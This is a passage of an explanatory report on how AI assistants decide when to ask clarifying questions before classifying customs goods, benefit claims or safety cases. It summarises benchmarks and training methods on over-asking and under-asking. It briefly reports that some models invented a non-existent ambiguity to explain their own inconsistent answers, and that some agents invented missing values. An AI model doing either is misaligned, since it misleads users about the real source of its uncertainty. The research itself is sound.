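The accuracy gain is an upper bound because another model answered the questions using the official customs ruling on the product, with the codes hidden. Gao and colleagues intended this to imitate an importer who knows the product well. When the answering model had only the original description, accuracy was 48.2%, about the same as the 49.2% without the scoring method. The classifier asked more questions then, but the answers contained no new facts. For the cough drops, the model now answered that they were packaged as a medicament, and the classifier chose pharmaceuticals.

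A real importer might not know some of what the ruling revealed. For example, the system asked which material gave an artificial flower made of plastic-coated fabric its "essential character", which is a legal judgment the ruling had already made. About 4% of the answers were of this kind, and 85% of them preceded a correct step, compared with 76% of answers about ordinary product facts.

Another question was whether butadiene, the main ingredient of a plastic, counts as an olefin. It does under the tariff convention, though a chemist might disagree. As with the AI Act's definitions, the assistant should look that up and ask the importer only about things she can observe, such as the wording on the packet or what the flower is made of.

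### Relevant questions that miss the decisive fact

A model can ask several sensible questions and still miss the one that matters. *Asking but Missing* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in requests for data. "Which districts had the most withdrawals?" could mean the most individual withdrawals or the largest total amount withdrawn. A model might ask how to handle ties and missing values, get correct answers, and then rank the districts by the wrong quantity.

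They had twelve models list their questions before writing a program. Another model answered the questions about rules and methods using the benchmark's reference program, and the answers to the factual ones came from the data. Every model became more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, went from 72% to 82%. The researchers then traced the remaining errors of four models. In 39% to 72% of those errors, the model had never asked about the decision that determined the result.

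In the failed cases, 84% of what the four models asked about was relevant, meaning that the correct program depended on it, but the questions covered only 75% of the decisions the program depended on. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of relevant questions and the lowest coverage. So an assistant's questions can all look sensible to someone reading the conversation while the decisive fact is still missing.

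Some of the missed decisions may have been impossible to anticipate. The benchmark treats one program as the correct reading of each request, and for about a third of the missed decisions, the request contained no clue to that reading.

A checklist helped more than general encouragement to ask. GPT-5.4-mini got 38% of the requests right without questions, 48% when it could ask any questions, and 66% when the prompt listed five kinds of decision to check. For the other two models in this comparison, the checklist added 10 to 14 percentage points, while unrestricted questions added only 3 or 4. The researchers had based the checklist on models' earlier mistakes on the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage. An agency could build its own checklist by collecting its misclassified cases and listing the facts that would have prevented the errors.

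### Ranking the questions

The assistant can rank candidate questions by how much each would improve its final choice. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) did this in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* for agents that edit documents, trade stocks and book travel. Their method lists the actions the user might want, estimates the probability of each, and works out which actions each question would distinguish between.

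Suppose an assistant thinks the cough drops are a medicine with probability 0.5, confectionery with probability 0.3 and a food supplement with probability 0.2. If it guesses now, it will be right half the time. Asking "Does the packet claim to relieve an illness?" would separate the medicine from the other two, assuming that only medicines make such claims. After a "yes" the assistant would know the drops are a medicine, and after a "no" it would choose confectionery. Its chance of being right would rise to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the question is worth 0.3. Asking about the flavor is worth 0 because the answer wouldn't help distinguish the categories. If the full label would distinguish all three, asking for a photo of it is worth 0.5, so the assistant should ask for the photo.

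This is the value-of-information calculation with every error treated as equally bad, so a customs office would still have to decide how serious each kind of error is. Suri and colleagues also deduct 0.5 each time a question returns to a detail the agent has already asked about. The agent stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a tenth of the leading candidate's probability, a threshold of 0.05 in this example.

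With GPT-4o, the method asked 1.39 questions per ambiguous task, while four alternatives asked between 2.07 and 3.42. It also got 60% of the actions completely right, compared with 43% to 56% for the alternatives. But it still asked roughly one question per task when the request was complete.

Two features of the method would cause trouble in classification. It treats all possible values of an unstated detail as equally likely, so it would start by assuming that half of all tenants rent from a relative. The deduction for repeating a question applies even if the user's first reply was useless. If the importer sends a blurred photo of the label, asking for another is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the assistant will guess.

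### Vague, contradictory and missing answers

*ClarifyMT-Bench*, by Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), tests what models do after a poor reply. Simulated users respond to a clarifying question in one of six ways, and the model decides whether to answer or ask again. The benchmark expects an answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and another question after the rest. These are the percentages of correct choices for five of the ten models:

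| Model | Precise | Vague | Off-topic | Contradictory | Factually wrong | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 82 | 89 | 82 | 70 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 84 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 95 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 85 | 91 | 89 | 89 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97 | 37 | 60 | 42 | 39 | 73 |

Much of this reflects each model's general tendency to ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after 92% of contradictory replies, but also after 63% of precise ones, so its high score doesn't show that it detected the contradictions. Qwen2.5 7B tended to answer regardless of what the user had said. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again after 85% of refusals, which would annoy most people.

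The benchmark offers only two choices, asking or classifying, and both can be wrong after a refusal. If the tenant won't say who her landlord is, asking again is pointless and telling her she qualifies is still premature. The assistant should give a conditional answer or defer.

Luo and colleagues improved the choices by having a model mark each detail as filled, missing or in conflict, and predict the user's type. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 71% to 88%. The system chose from the same six types the researchers used to generate the replies, so it would probably help less with real people. Marking conflicts should still be useful, because the assistant can quote both statements and ask which is right.

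Simulated users are also easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 29% of human customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o playing a customer. GPT-4o's messages were polite about three times as often as the humans' were.

Sometimes the person doesn't know the answer. Even with the customs ruling available, Gao and colleagues' system was told that the information was unavailable in 14% of all replies and in 26% of replies to questions about measurements. Rewording the question may help if the person could find out by looking at a label or a lease, but not if the fact is on file at a factory abroad.

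### Answers that favor the person giving them

None of these studies tested real applicants who stood to gain from a particular answer, but a calculation shows how false answers make a question less useful. Suppose one in ten tenants who apply for the rent supplement rents from a relative, and half of those tenants deny it when asked. A "yes" is then convincing, because nobody gains by inventing it. A "no" lowers the chance that the landlord is a relative only from 10% to about 5%, rather than to zero as it would if everyone were honest. An assistant can therefore accept an answer that counts against the applicant more readily than one that helps her, and save any checking for answers that help.

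An honest person can also give a misleading answer if the question suggests one. A tenant who rents from her brother may truthfully say yes to "You rent from a private landlord, right?", because he is one. "Who owns the flat, and are you related to them?" would prompt her to mention the relationship. In the study by Hu and colleagues, 69% to 78% of the models' individual questions asked for confirmation of a rule the model had already proposed. This did little harm there, because the reply also stated the correct rule. The study didn't compare different wordings, so it can't show how often suggestive questions produce misleading answers.

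### When the fact stays missing

Suppose the importer of the cough drops only resells them and doesn't know whether the maker sells them as a medicine. The assistant has several options left:

| Option | For the cough drops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | Check the maker's website or customs rulings on similar drops | The record may be old or describe another product |
| Conditional answer | "Confectionery, unless the maker sells them as a medicine" | A customs form needs one code |
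| Provisional category | Enter confectionery and state the assumption | The next person may use the code and ignore the note |
| Protective default | Use the category with the stricter requirements | It may be wrong and cost the importer money |
| Pass to a person | Ask a customs broker or request an official ruling | It takes time, and the person may lack the fact too |

A lookup usually comes first, and it is also a good check on answers that people have reason to shade.

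A provisional category, like any stated assumption, has to be seen by someone who can still correct it. The assistant can therefore use one in a draft customs declaration that a broker will review, but not in a declaration that goes straight to customs.

Which default is protective depends on whom it is meant to protect. The town closes the balcony and accepts that some closures will be unnecessary. For the rent supplement, "not eligible" protects the town's money but could leave the tenant without her home, while "eligible" pays her rent now but may leave her with a debt. An agency has to decide in advance which of these errors it would rather make.

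Passing the case to a person can be better than either label. Suppose nobody can see the underside of the balcony, but an official can find out whether it is dangerous by calling the building's manager, which counts as a loss of 3. With the losses used earlier (100 for a missed danger and 10 for a false alarm), passing the case on is better than labeling it when the chance of danger is between 3% and 70%. This assumes that the official can find out. An official who only rereads the man's message faces the same choice as the assistant. The town should use the protective default and keep the balcony closed until the official has called.

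A conditional answer can also include a protective default. For example, models told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to go to the emergency department if they couldn't check their readings.

No study appears to compare all five options on the same cases, but Berant and colleagues compared some of them on questions about financial documents. When a question was ambiguous, Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, scored 52 out of 100 if it guessed, 55 if it answered for several readings, and 63 if it asked first. Answering for several readings also lowered its score on clear questions from 72 to 63. A stronger model might write better conditional answers, but this result is a reason to ask when the person can answer.

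### Can a model choose between these options?

Berant and colleagues also told models what each question would cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked in 24% of cases when questions were free and 50% when they cost the most, though it should have asked less often as the cost rose. Gemini 3 Flash did better, dropping from 34% to 22%.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, tried giving models more information about their own uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each question, showed them to the same model, and had it decide what to do. It should answer if the samples agreed, ask the user if they reflected different readings of the question, and abstain if they simply contradicted each other.

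They list four conditions for a useful question: a direct answer would be wrong, the user can supply what is missing, the model couldn't get it another way, and the model knows enough to use the reply. The right response depends on which condition fails. If the importer doesn't know the fact, the assistant needs one of the fallbacks above. If a record contains it, the assistant should read the record. If the assistant wouldn't know what to do with the reply, a person should take over.

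By default, the six models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 14B, asked or abstained on only about 3% of 1,832 trivia questions. With the sampled answers, they became good at recognizing when they were likely to be wrong. Qwen3 14B's ordinary answers had been right on 69% of the questions it now chose to answer, but on only 12% of those where it abstained. Its accuracy rose from 40% to between 59% and 64%, depending on the prompt, but mostly because the score excluded questions it abstained on.

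The models were much worse at telling whether the user could resolve the uncertainty. Of the test questions on which they chose to ask for clarification, 55% to 64% were ambiguous, compared with 58.5% of all the test questions, so they would have done about as well by choosing at random. Some models invented an ambiguity to explain their own inconsistent answers. For example, when a model's sampled answers named different actors for the same role, it might ask which film adaptation the user meant, although only one existed.

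A customs assistant that made this mistake would ask the importer to choose between categories that don't exist. An assistant that can read the tariff schedule could check that a distinction appears there before asking about it, although Baan and colleagues left looking up information for future work.

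## What does asking too much cost?

In the balcony example, every question cost 1 unit. *Over-asking* means asking for facts that could not change the category or that are worth less than the question costs. To recognize it, a town has to know what that cost includes. Answering takes time and effort, delays the result, and may reveal private facts. It can also make people give up or answer the next question carelessly.

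A question that takes five seconds to answer can delay a case by a day if the person has already closed the chat. Answers can also come too late to help. In office tasks done by AI agents, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that facts about the goal helped only if they arrived in the first 10% of the work, while supplying missing inputs still helped until about halfway. Needless deferral also causes delay. For example, the stricter Colorado prompt made GPT 5.2 worse at deciding complete claims.

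The tenant has to mention her family to settle whether her landlord is a relative. If the assistant also asks why she lost her job, she reveals something the scheme doesn't use. European lenders face legal limits on such questions, but even lawful ones can be unpleasant. *The Experience of Administrative Burdens in SNAP and Medicaid* (2025) counts stress and stigma among the burdens of dealing with a benefits system.

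### People who give up

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* shows that people often stop answering after a few questions. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an assistant, which could ask up to 15 questions. They could stop at any time and still get an image, and they answered a median of three questions per round. People who need a benefit may be more patient, but an assistant that might get only three answers should ask about the decisive facts first.

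Giving up partway through the questions is more serious when it leaves a person with nothing. Researchers on public services use the term *administrative burden* for the difficulties people have in dealing with government. The Institute for Research on Poverty (2020) divides it into learning costs (such as finding out whether one is eligible), compliance costs, and psychological costs. An assistant that explains the rules can reduce the learning costs, but every question it asks adds to the compliance and psychological costs.

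These burdens keep eligible people from getting benefits. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* describes a field experiment with 65,000 Los Angeles applicants for SNAP, the US food assistance program. Some could choose when to start the required interview, which raised approvals by six percentage points and doubled early approvals. Pierce and Moulton (2023), in *The Effects of Administrative Burden on Program Equity and Performance*, studied a program for homeowners at risk of foreclosure. After the program simplified its application and shortened waiting times, the rate at which people received help rose by 23%.

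Neither study isolated the effect of the number of questions. The Los Angeles experiment changed when the interview took place, and the foreclosure program changed two things at once. But the results suggest that the same question is less of a burden when people can answer it at a convenient time, which is an advantage of a chat over a scheduled call.

Small losses from each question add up. Suppose each question makes 2% of the remaining tenants abandon the chat. Of 1,000 tenants, 900 qualify and 100 don't because they rent from a relative. Asking only about the landlord loses 18 eligible tenants but prevents 100 wrong payments, if answers are truthful. Asking ten questions loses about 165 eligible tenants, and if the other nine questions are irrelevant, they prevent no more errors. An eligible tenant who gives up goes without the payment, just as if she had been wrongly denied, but the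 town's error statistics won't include her because the town never decided her case.

### Careless answers

Users who keep answering questions may pay less attention to them. The best evidence comes from research on AI agents that ask for permission before acting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review when short of time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cautions that fatigue from repeated prompts makes users more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

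Some people turn the questions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through automatically. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

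None of these studies measured how accurately people answer factual questions, which is a different task from approving an action. But the same habit could do a lot of harm in classification. A man who has answered "no" to eight irrelevant questions about his balcony may also say "no" to the one about its underside without looking. At a 20% chance of danger, that question was worth asking only if he was right more than 75% of the time, and the needless questions before it could reduce his accuracy below that level.

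### Limiting the number of questions

One remedy is a fixed limit on questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, using customer service tasks from retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Simulated users started with a vague request and gave details only when asked.

The researchers scored burden by adding 1 for every optional question, up to 1 more if it was hard to read, and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking. A question counted as worth asking if the task required the answer, the user could supply it, and the agent couldn't find it in the conversation or look it up. Another model rated the questions.

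To check the score, two annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the higher-scoring one more tiring in 75% of their judgments, excluding ties. Ratings of whether the questions were worth asking predicted the more tiring conversation almost as well on their own (74%), while the questions' word count was barely better than chance (57%). Pointless questions apparently bother people more than long ones, although the annotators were reading simulated conversations rather than answering the questions.

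Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.8 optional questions per task. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the burden by 73%, 52% and 36%. With these limits, the agents still earned 86% to 94% of the task reward, the score for completing the task correctly. Telling them to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%.

The reward figures understate how much the limits reduced the benefit of asking, because the agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. The limits preserved only 49% to 80% of the reward that asking added. The burden score also leaves out exchanges that company rules required, such as identity checks. When Zhang and colleagues included those, the limits reduced the burden by 17% to 38%.

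A larger problem for consequential cases is that the reward doesn't distinguish mild failures from serious ones. With a limit of one, the agents asked two fewer questions per task and lost 7.1 points of reward out of 100. If each point represents one failed task in a hundred, the limit saved about 28 questions for every additional failure. Limits of two and three saved about 35. In the balcony example, a false alarm is as bad as 10 questions and a missed danger is as bad as 100. Saving 28 to 35 questions per additional failure would therefore be worthwhile if those failures were all false alarms, but harmful if they were all missed dangers.

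Once the agents reached the limit, they had to continue without the missing information. In classification, that leads to premature answers whenever the missing fact is decisive. If a town wants a limit, it could have the assistant defer on reaching it instead of classifying the case.

A limit also does not improve the questions, and an agent can ask many of them and still miss most of what it needs. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions when it had no limit and gained 5.5 points of reward over asking nothing, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points. On the shopping tasks, agents without a limit learned only 31% of the requirements that the shopper had left out.

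Zhang and colleagues had more success when the agent checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and its own findings. With the same limits, this lowered the burden by another 13%. The check removed 20% of low-rated questions but only 5% of high-rated ones.

### Asking only if the result would change

*CLARA* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) describes a system that tests whether an ambiguity matters before asking the user about it. The system answers questions about cancer databases, such as how common mutations in the gene TP53 are in a type of lung cancer. The answer may depend on whether "mutations" includes every change to the protein or only those that cut it short, and on whether to count all patients or only those whose tumors were tested. The system runs the query both ways and asks the user only if the two percentages differ by more than 5 points, or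 by more than 10% of their average.

Most ambiguities were harmless. Of 330 pairs of readings, 215 gave nearly the same result. The type of mutation mattered in 79 of 82 pairs, but which patients to count mattered in only 17 of 124.

The researchers then tested the system on 120 questions written by a language model, half of which had an ambiguity that mattered. CLARA asked about all 60 of those but also interrupted the user on 13 of the 60 harmless ones. A second system, which used a trained classifier to identify the detail a question had left open, interrupted on only two harmless questions but missed one that mattered. CLARA used fixed rules first, then the classifier, and asked the user if neither gave a clear result. All 13 of its needless interruptions were about which patients to count.

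The second system was more accurate overall, at 97.5% compared with 89.2%. But CLARA had one fewer miss and asked 11 more needless questions, so it was the better choice if a miss was more than 11 times as bad as a needless question. Harmless ambiguities were more common in the full set of 330 pairs, and with that mix a miss would have to be about 21 times as bad. By the town's figures, CLARA's approach would suit cases where the risk is a missed danger, and the other would suit cases where the risk is a false alarm. But a difference of one miss could easily be due to chance, and with only 60 cases, CLARA's true miss rate could be as high as 6%.

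A benefits assistant could use the same method if the town wrote its rules as a program. The assistant would run the rules with each possible value of an unstated fact and ask about that fact only if the label changed. It would then not need to ask the tenant with 40,000 in savings about her landlord.

### Feeling understood

Even useful questions can have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how being asked questions changes how people treat the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half received the assistant's recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of each person's three recommendations broke one requirement listed on the screen. For example, the smart lock had to be in place within a week. If a participant said she preferred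 to install it herself, the assistant might recommend one she could install herself but that took two weeks to arrive.

People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, while the other group spent 81. They also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't report trusting the assistant more.

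Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fit these people's preferences better. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% compared with 61%). But they accepted flawed recommendations more often when the flaw concerned a topic they had been asked about (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%). Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the conversation itself or the better fit caused this, because each question affected both. The participants also had nothing at stake, and they rated the questions as useful, so pointless questions might not have the same effect.

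If the effect carries over to benefits, an assistant could ask the tenant about her landlord and then apply an outdated rule about relatives, and the rule is where she would be least likely to look for a mistake. Satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal the problem. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes an earlier study of voice search in which clarifying questions improved people's experience even when the results were no better.

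### Inferring first and correcting later

An assistant can avoid many questions by stating the likely answer and letting the person object. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, recommends this when a question would be trivial. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant a different Rochester. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to this advice.

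The argument for this approach is that everyone gets an answer immediately, and only the minority for whom the assumption is wrong have to reply. Nobody gives up partway through a long list of questions and leaves without an answer. People also see the assumption next to its result, which may make it clearer why the fact matters.

Correcting an answer takes effort too. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) surveyed 12 heavy users of language models, who complained about retyping the same corrections and rereading long answers to find the one line that mattered. The assistant should therefore briefly state any decisive assumption next to the label.

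How well this works depends on how many people notice a wrong assumption. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants who answered no questions pointed out the flaw in 38% of the flawed recommendations. Suppose one in ten tenants rents from a relative, and 38% of those tenants notice the wrong assumption. About 6 in every 100 tenants would then keep a wrong label. If answers are truthful, asking all 100 would be better whenever a wrong label is more than about 16 times as bad as a question. A clearly stated assumption should be easier to notice than a flaw in a 200-word recommendation. If 80% of the tenants who rent from a relative noticed it, the threshold would rise to about 50 times as bad.

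A long list of assumptions makes the wrong one harder to find. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested an agent that turns an engineer's brief into a specification for software that designs mechanical parts. The agent noted an assumption in five of its six wrong specifications, but also in 19 of the 41 correct ones. An engineer who checked every specification with such a note would have caught most of the errors, but about four in five checks would have found nothing wrong. Letting the agent ask questions fixed all six errors, but the agent also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete.

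The approach fails when the person can't see the assumption. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) describes an assistant that filled in health questionnaires. When one user said she had some problems falling asleep, it also inferred "somewhat" for her sleep in general, which was probably harmless. Another user entered height and weight in the wrong order, and the assistant accepted a height of 59 cm and a weight of 165 kg without asking. If only the finished form goes to a clinic, the patient may never get a chance to correct it. Likewise, a tenant may never get a chance to correct the assistant if it writes "eligible" in a field the tenant never sees.

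Seeing the assumption isn't enough if the person doesn't understand it or gains from leaving it uncorrected. Most tenants wouldn't know what "assuming an arm's-length tenancy" means. A tenant who does know and rents from her brother may keep quiet, since the assumption gets her the money. If the assistant asks her directly, she at least has to give a false answer to get it.

It also fails when the label takes effect before anyone can object. OpenAI makes an exception to its advice when a wrong assumption would do too much harm, and warns about irreversible side effects. For example, if a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the name of the medication instead of guessing, because the user may take the pill before finding out that the guess was wrong. A formal right to object doesn't solve this problem either. Michigan seized Grant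 Bauserman's tax refund before resolving his protest.

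## How can a model be trained to judge when to ask?

Instructions can make a model ask more often, but not always in the right cases. Developers can also try to train a model to judge when to ask, which is easier if they know why so many models answer when they should ask.

The usual explanation for why models ask too few questions is that their training penalizes asking. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it on *preference data*, in which a person or another model compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Suppose a rater has to choose between telling a tenant "You qualify" and asking "Are you related to your landlord?" The rater may prefer "You qualify" because it looks complete, while the question gives the tenant no information yet and the rater never sees the better answer it would have made possible.

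*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues) offers this explanation as a conjecture, and *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) also calls it speculation. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) provides some direct evidence. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on these preferences and had it play the supporter in emotional support conversations. As training continued, its clarifying questions coincided less with the points where human supporters had asked one.

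But even before this training, the model asked for clarification in only about 0.5% of its turns, compared with 0.9% afterward and 3% for the human supporters. Preference data can't explain why the rate was so low to begin with. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that an earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict the next word, leads AI agents to invent a missing value when a tool requires one. Rating single replies therefore probably makes the problem worse, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

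### Rating a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed rating a clarifying question only after the user has replied and the model has given its final answer. They used factual questions with several accepted answers, and treated each answer as what a different simulated user wanted. For each factual question, the model produced seven candidate responses: one direct answer and six clarifying questions. A simulator replied to each clarifying question as each user, and the model then answered. Each candidate's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tied, the direct answer won. They then trained the model on pairs of candidates to make it more likely to produce the better one.

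Suppose they applied this method to ten tenants, one of whom rents from a relative. Answering "You qualify" is right for nine of them. Asking about the landlord first leads to the right answer for all ten, so that question ranks above answering immediately. Asking about age still leads to only nine right answers, the same as "You qualify", and a tie goes to the direct answer.

Llama 3 8B had an F1 score of 24.8 out of 100 when it answered directly. A version trained to imitate example questions, which always asked, scored 31.5, and training on the new ratings raised this to 36.5. The researchers also tried ranking the questions with an existing reward model, a program trained on 3.8 million single-reply comparisons to score replies. That version scored 30.9, slightly less than imitation alone. The same reward model helped Llama 2 and made little difference to Gemma, so single-reply ratings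 were at best an unreliable guide to which questions were useful.

The method was less successful at teaching models *when* to ask. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, its choices matched human judgments of whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The method isn't designed to produce this match, though, since it also favors questions that help the model answer a clear request.

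For classification, the ratings have two weaknesses. Each accepted answer counts as one user, so a rare situation weighs as much as a common one. Half the simulated users for the tenant's message would rent from a relative, instead of one in ten. The ratings also don't penalize questions, apart from the rule about ties, so a question that helps one user in 200 beats the direct answer, however much it bothers the other 199.

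*Learning to Clarify* (2024) introduced ACT, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one that asks a question and one that answers, including replies the model produced itself. *CollabLLM* (2025) rated a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue after it and scoring the whole conversation.

### Rewarding what the answer reveals

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which question helped. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward each question separately. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to assist an agent that handles requests from customers of shops and airlines. Whenever the agent uses one of its tools, the small model either asks the customer a question or stays silent. During training, the researchers know the customer's true goal, and the reward is the increase in its log-probability:

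reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)]

L is the length of the written goal in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Dividing by L stops long goals from earning larger rewards. Staying silent earns a reward of zero.

Suppose the goal is a single token that states whether the tenant's landlord is a relative, and the model initially gives a 10% probability that he is. If he is her brother and she says so, the probability of the true answer rises from 0.1 to 1, and the reward is log(1/0.1) = 2.30. If he is a stranger and she says so, the probability of the true answer rises from 0.9 to 1, and the reward is 0.11. The average reward across tenants is about 0.33. Asking her age earns no reward, because her answer doesn't change either probability.

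In one of the researchers' examples, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray ones. Asking whether the customer still wants the gray pair lowers the average log-probability of the tokens in the customer's goal from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking for the payment method reveals a gift card number that is part of the goal. This raises the average from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, and makes a typical token of the goal almost twice as probable.

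With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rate was 15.4% without questions and 17.8% with the trained questioner. Before training, the same small model asked 4.2 questions per task instead of 1.3, and the success rate was 14.9%. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another model rated highly, the success rate fell to 13.2%, which is more evidence against judging a question by how good it looks.

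The improvement is small partly because the agent was weak. Even when given the customer's full goal at the start, it succeeded only 18% of the time. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, the trained questioner raised success from 33.3% to 39.7%. An untrained Qwen3-8B reached 39.6% but asked nearly four times as many questions.

In a separate test, Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions. The agent's success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at an intermediate limit, then leveled off or fell. They suggest that redundant exchanges distract the agent. The best limit is uncertain because the tests used only 165 tasks. Still, the result is a reason not to reward a model simply for asking.

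The reward also depends on what counts as the goal. A customer service agent needs the gift card number, so a question that reveals it should earn a reward. If a town used each tenant's entire file as the goal, the model would also be rewarded for asking about a tenant's age and old job. For classification, the goal should be the correct label. Even then, the reward measures how much the model learned rather than how much harm the question prevented.

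### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a similar measure of what the answer reveals and add a second reward for the decision to ask:

| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous, such as a request for a figure without specifying the year. The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. When it was trained without the reward for when to ask, these rates fell to 17% and 4%. When it was trained without the reward for what to ask, it still asked for clarification on 76% of the ambiguous requests, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

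Even with this selectivity, about three in five of the trained model's questions would be unnecessary on a mix of requests like the dataset's, where only 16% are ambiguous and the rest are clear.

The table of rewards also reflects a judgment about how bad each mistake is. Failing to ask when necessary scores 0.6 less than asking, and asking unnecessarily scores 0.3 less than not asking. With these rewards alone, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. A missed question is therefore twice as bad as an unnecessary one, whereas the town considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a question. A developer who copied these numbers for the balcony assistant would be setting safety policy, perhaps without realizing it.

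Some reward schemes penalize certain mistakes more than others. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2.0 for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that addresses none of the missing points. A question earns 0.8 for covering some of them and 1.0 for covering all. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) reduces the reward the longer a model waits before asking, which should help with models that notice a gap in their reasoning but answer anyway.

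### Learning from requests that only look ambiguous

Models can also learn from labeled examples, without any reward. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, collected about 3,900 labeled conversations for training. The user's last message was ambiguous in some and plainly clear in others. The remaining 821 were *hard negatives*, in which the last message looks ambiguous but isn't. For example, a user who has already said that she works in the Northeast division asks when "this division" offers its services.

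The researchers fine-tuned small models on most of these conversations and tested them on the rest. They gave other models only written instructions. The percentages of cases in which four of them asked were:

| Model | Ambiguous | Plainly clear | Looks ambiguous but isn't | Ask precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructed | 93 | 28 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, instructed | 48 | 10 | 8 | 67 |
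| Granite-4.1-3B, instructed | 27 | 12 | 44 | 32 |
| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 91 | 1 | 4 | 96 |

GPT-4o missed about half of the ambiguous messages. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, caught nearly all of them, which shows that large models don't always ask too few questions. But half of the questions it asked were unnecessary. The fine-tuned model, with only 3 billion parameters, made the right choice in 96.6% of all cases, compared with 79.4% for GPT-4o and 73.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

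The model needed hard negatives, messages that only look ambiguous, to learn when not to ask. When He and colleagues removed them from the training data of a similar model, Granite-4.0-micro, it asked for clarification on 65% of such messages, up from 13%. It also caught 97% of the truly ambiguous messages, up from 85%, so a test without hard negatives would have made the worse training set look better. The version trained on all the data was right in over 90% of cases in banking and telecoms, two fields it hadn't trained on.

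The comparison favors the fine-tuned models, because they learned from thousands of examples of what the researchers consider ambiguous. The boundary isn't always obvious to people either, since two annotators disagreed on 4 of the 20 hard negatives they both labeled. The conversations also test a narrower skill than classifying a consequential case requires. In nearly all of them, the problem is what a word or phrase refers to, such as which credit card the user means. The tenant's message has no unclear phrase, so a model trained on this dataset might not ask about her landlord.

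Training a model with rewards can work less well than training it to imitate good examples. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compared training methods on conversations in which the model has to work out what a person is referring to. Only one reward-based method matched or beat imitation. When a conversation needed three questions, the model trained on examples asked exactly three 67% of the time. A model trained with ArCHer, a reward-based method, did so 34% of the time and usually stopped one question too early.

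### Users who always know the answer

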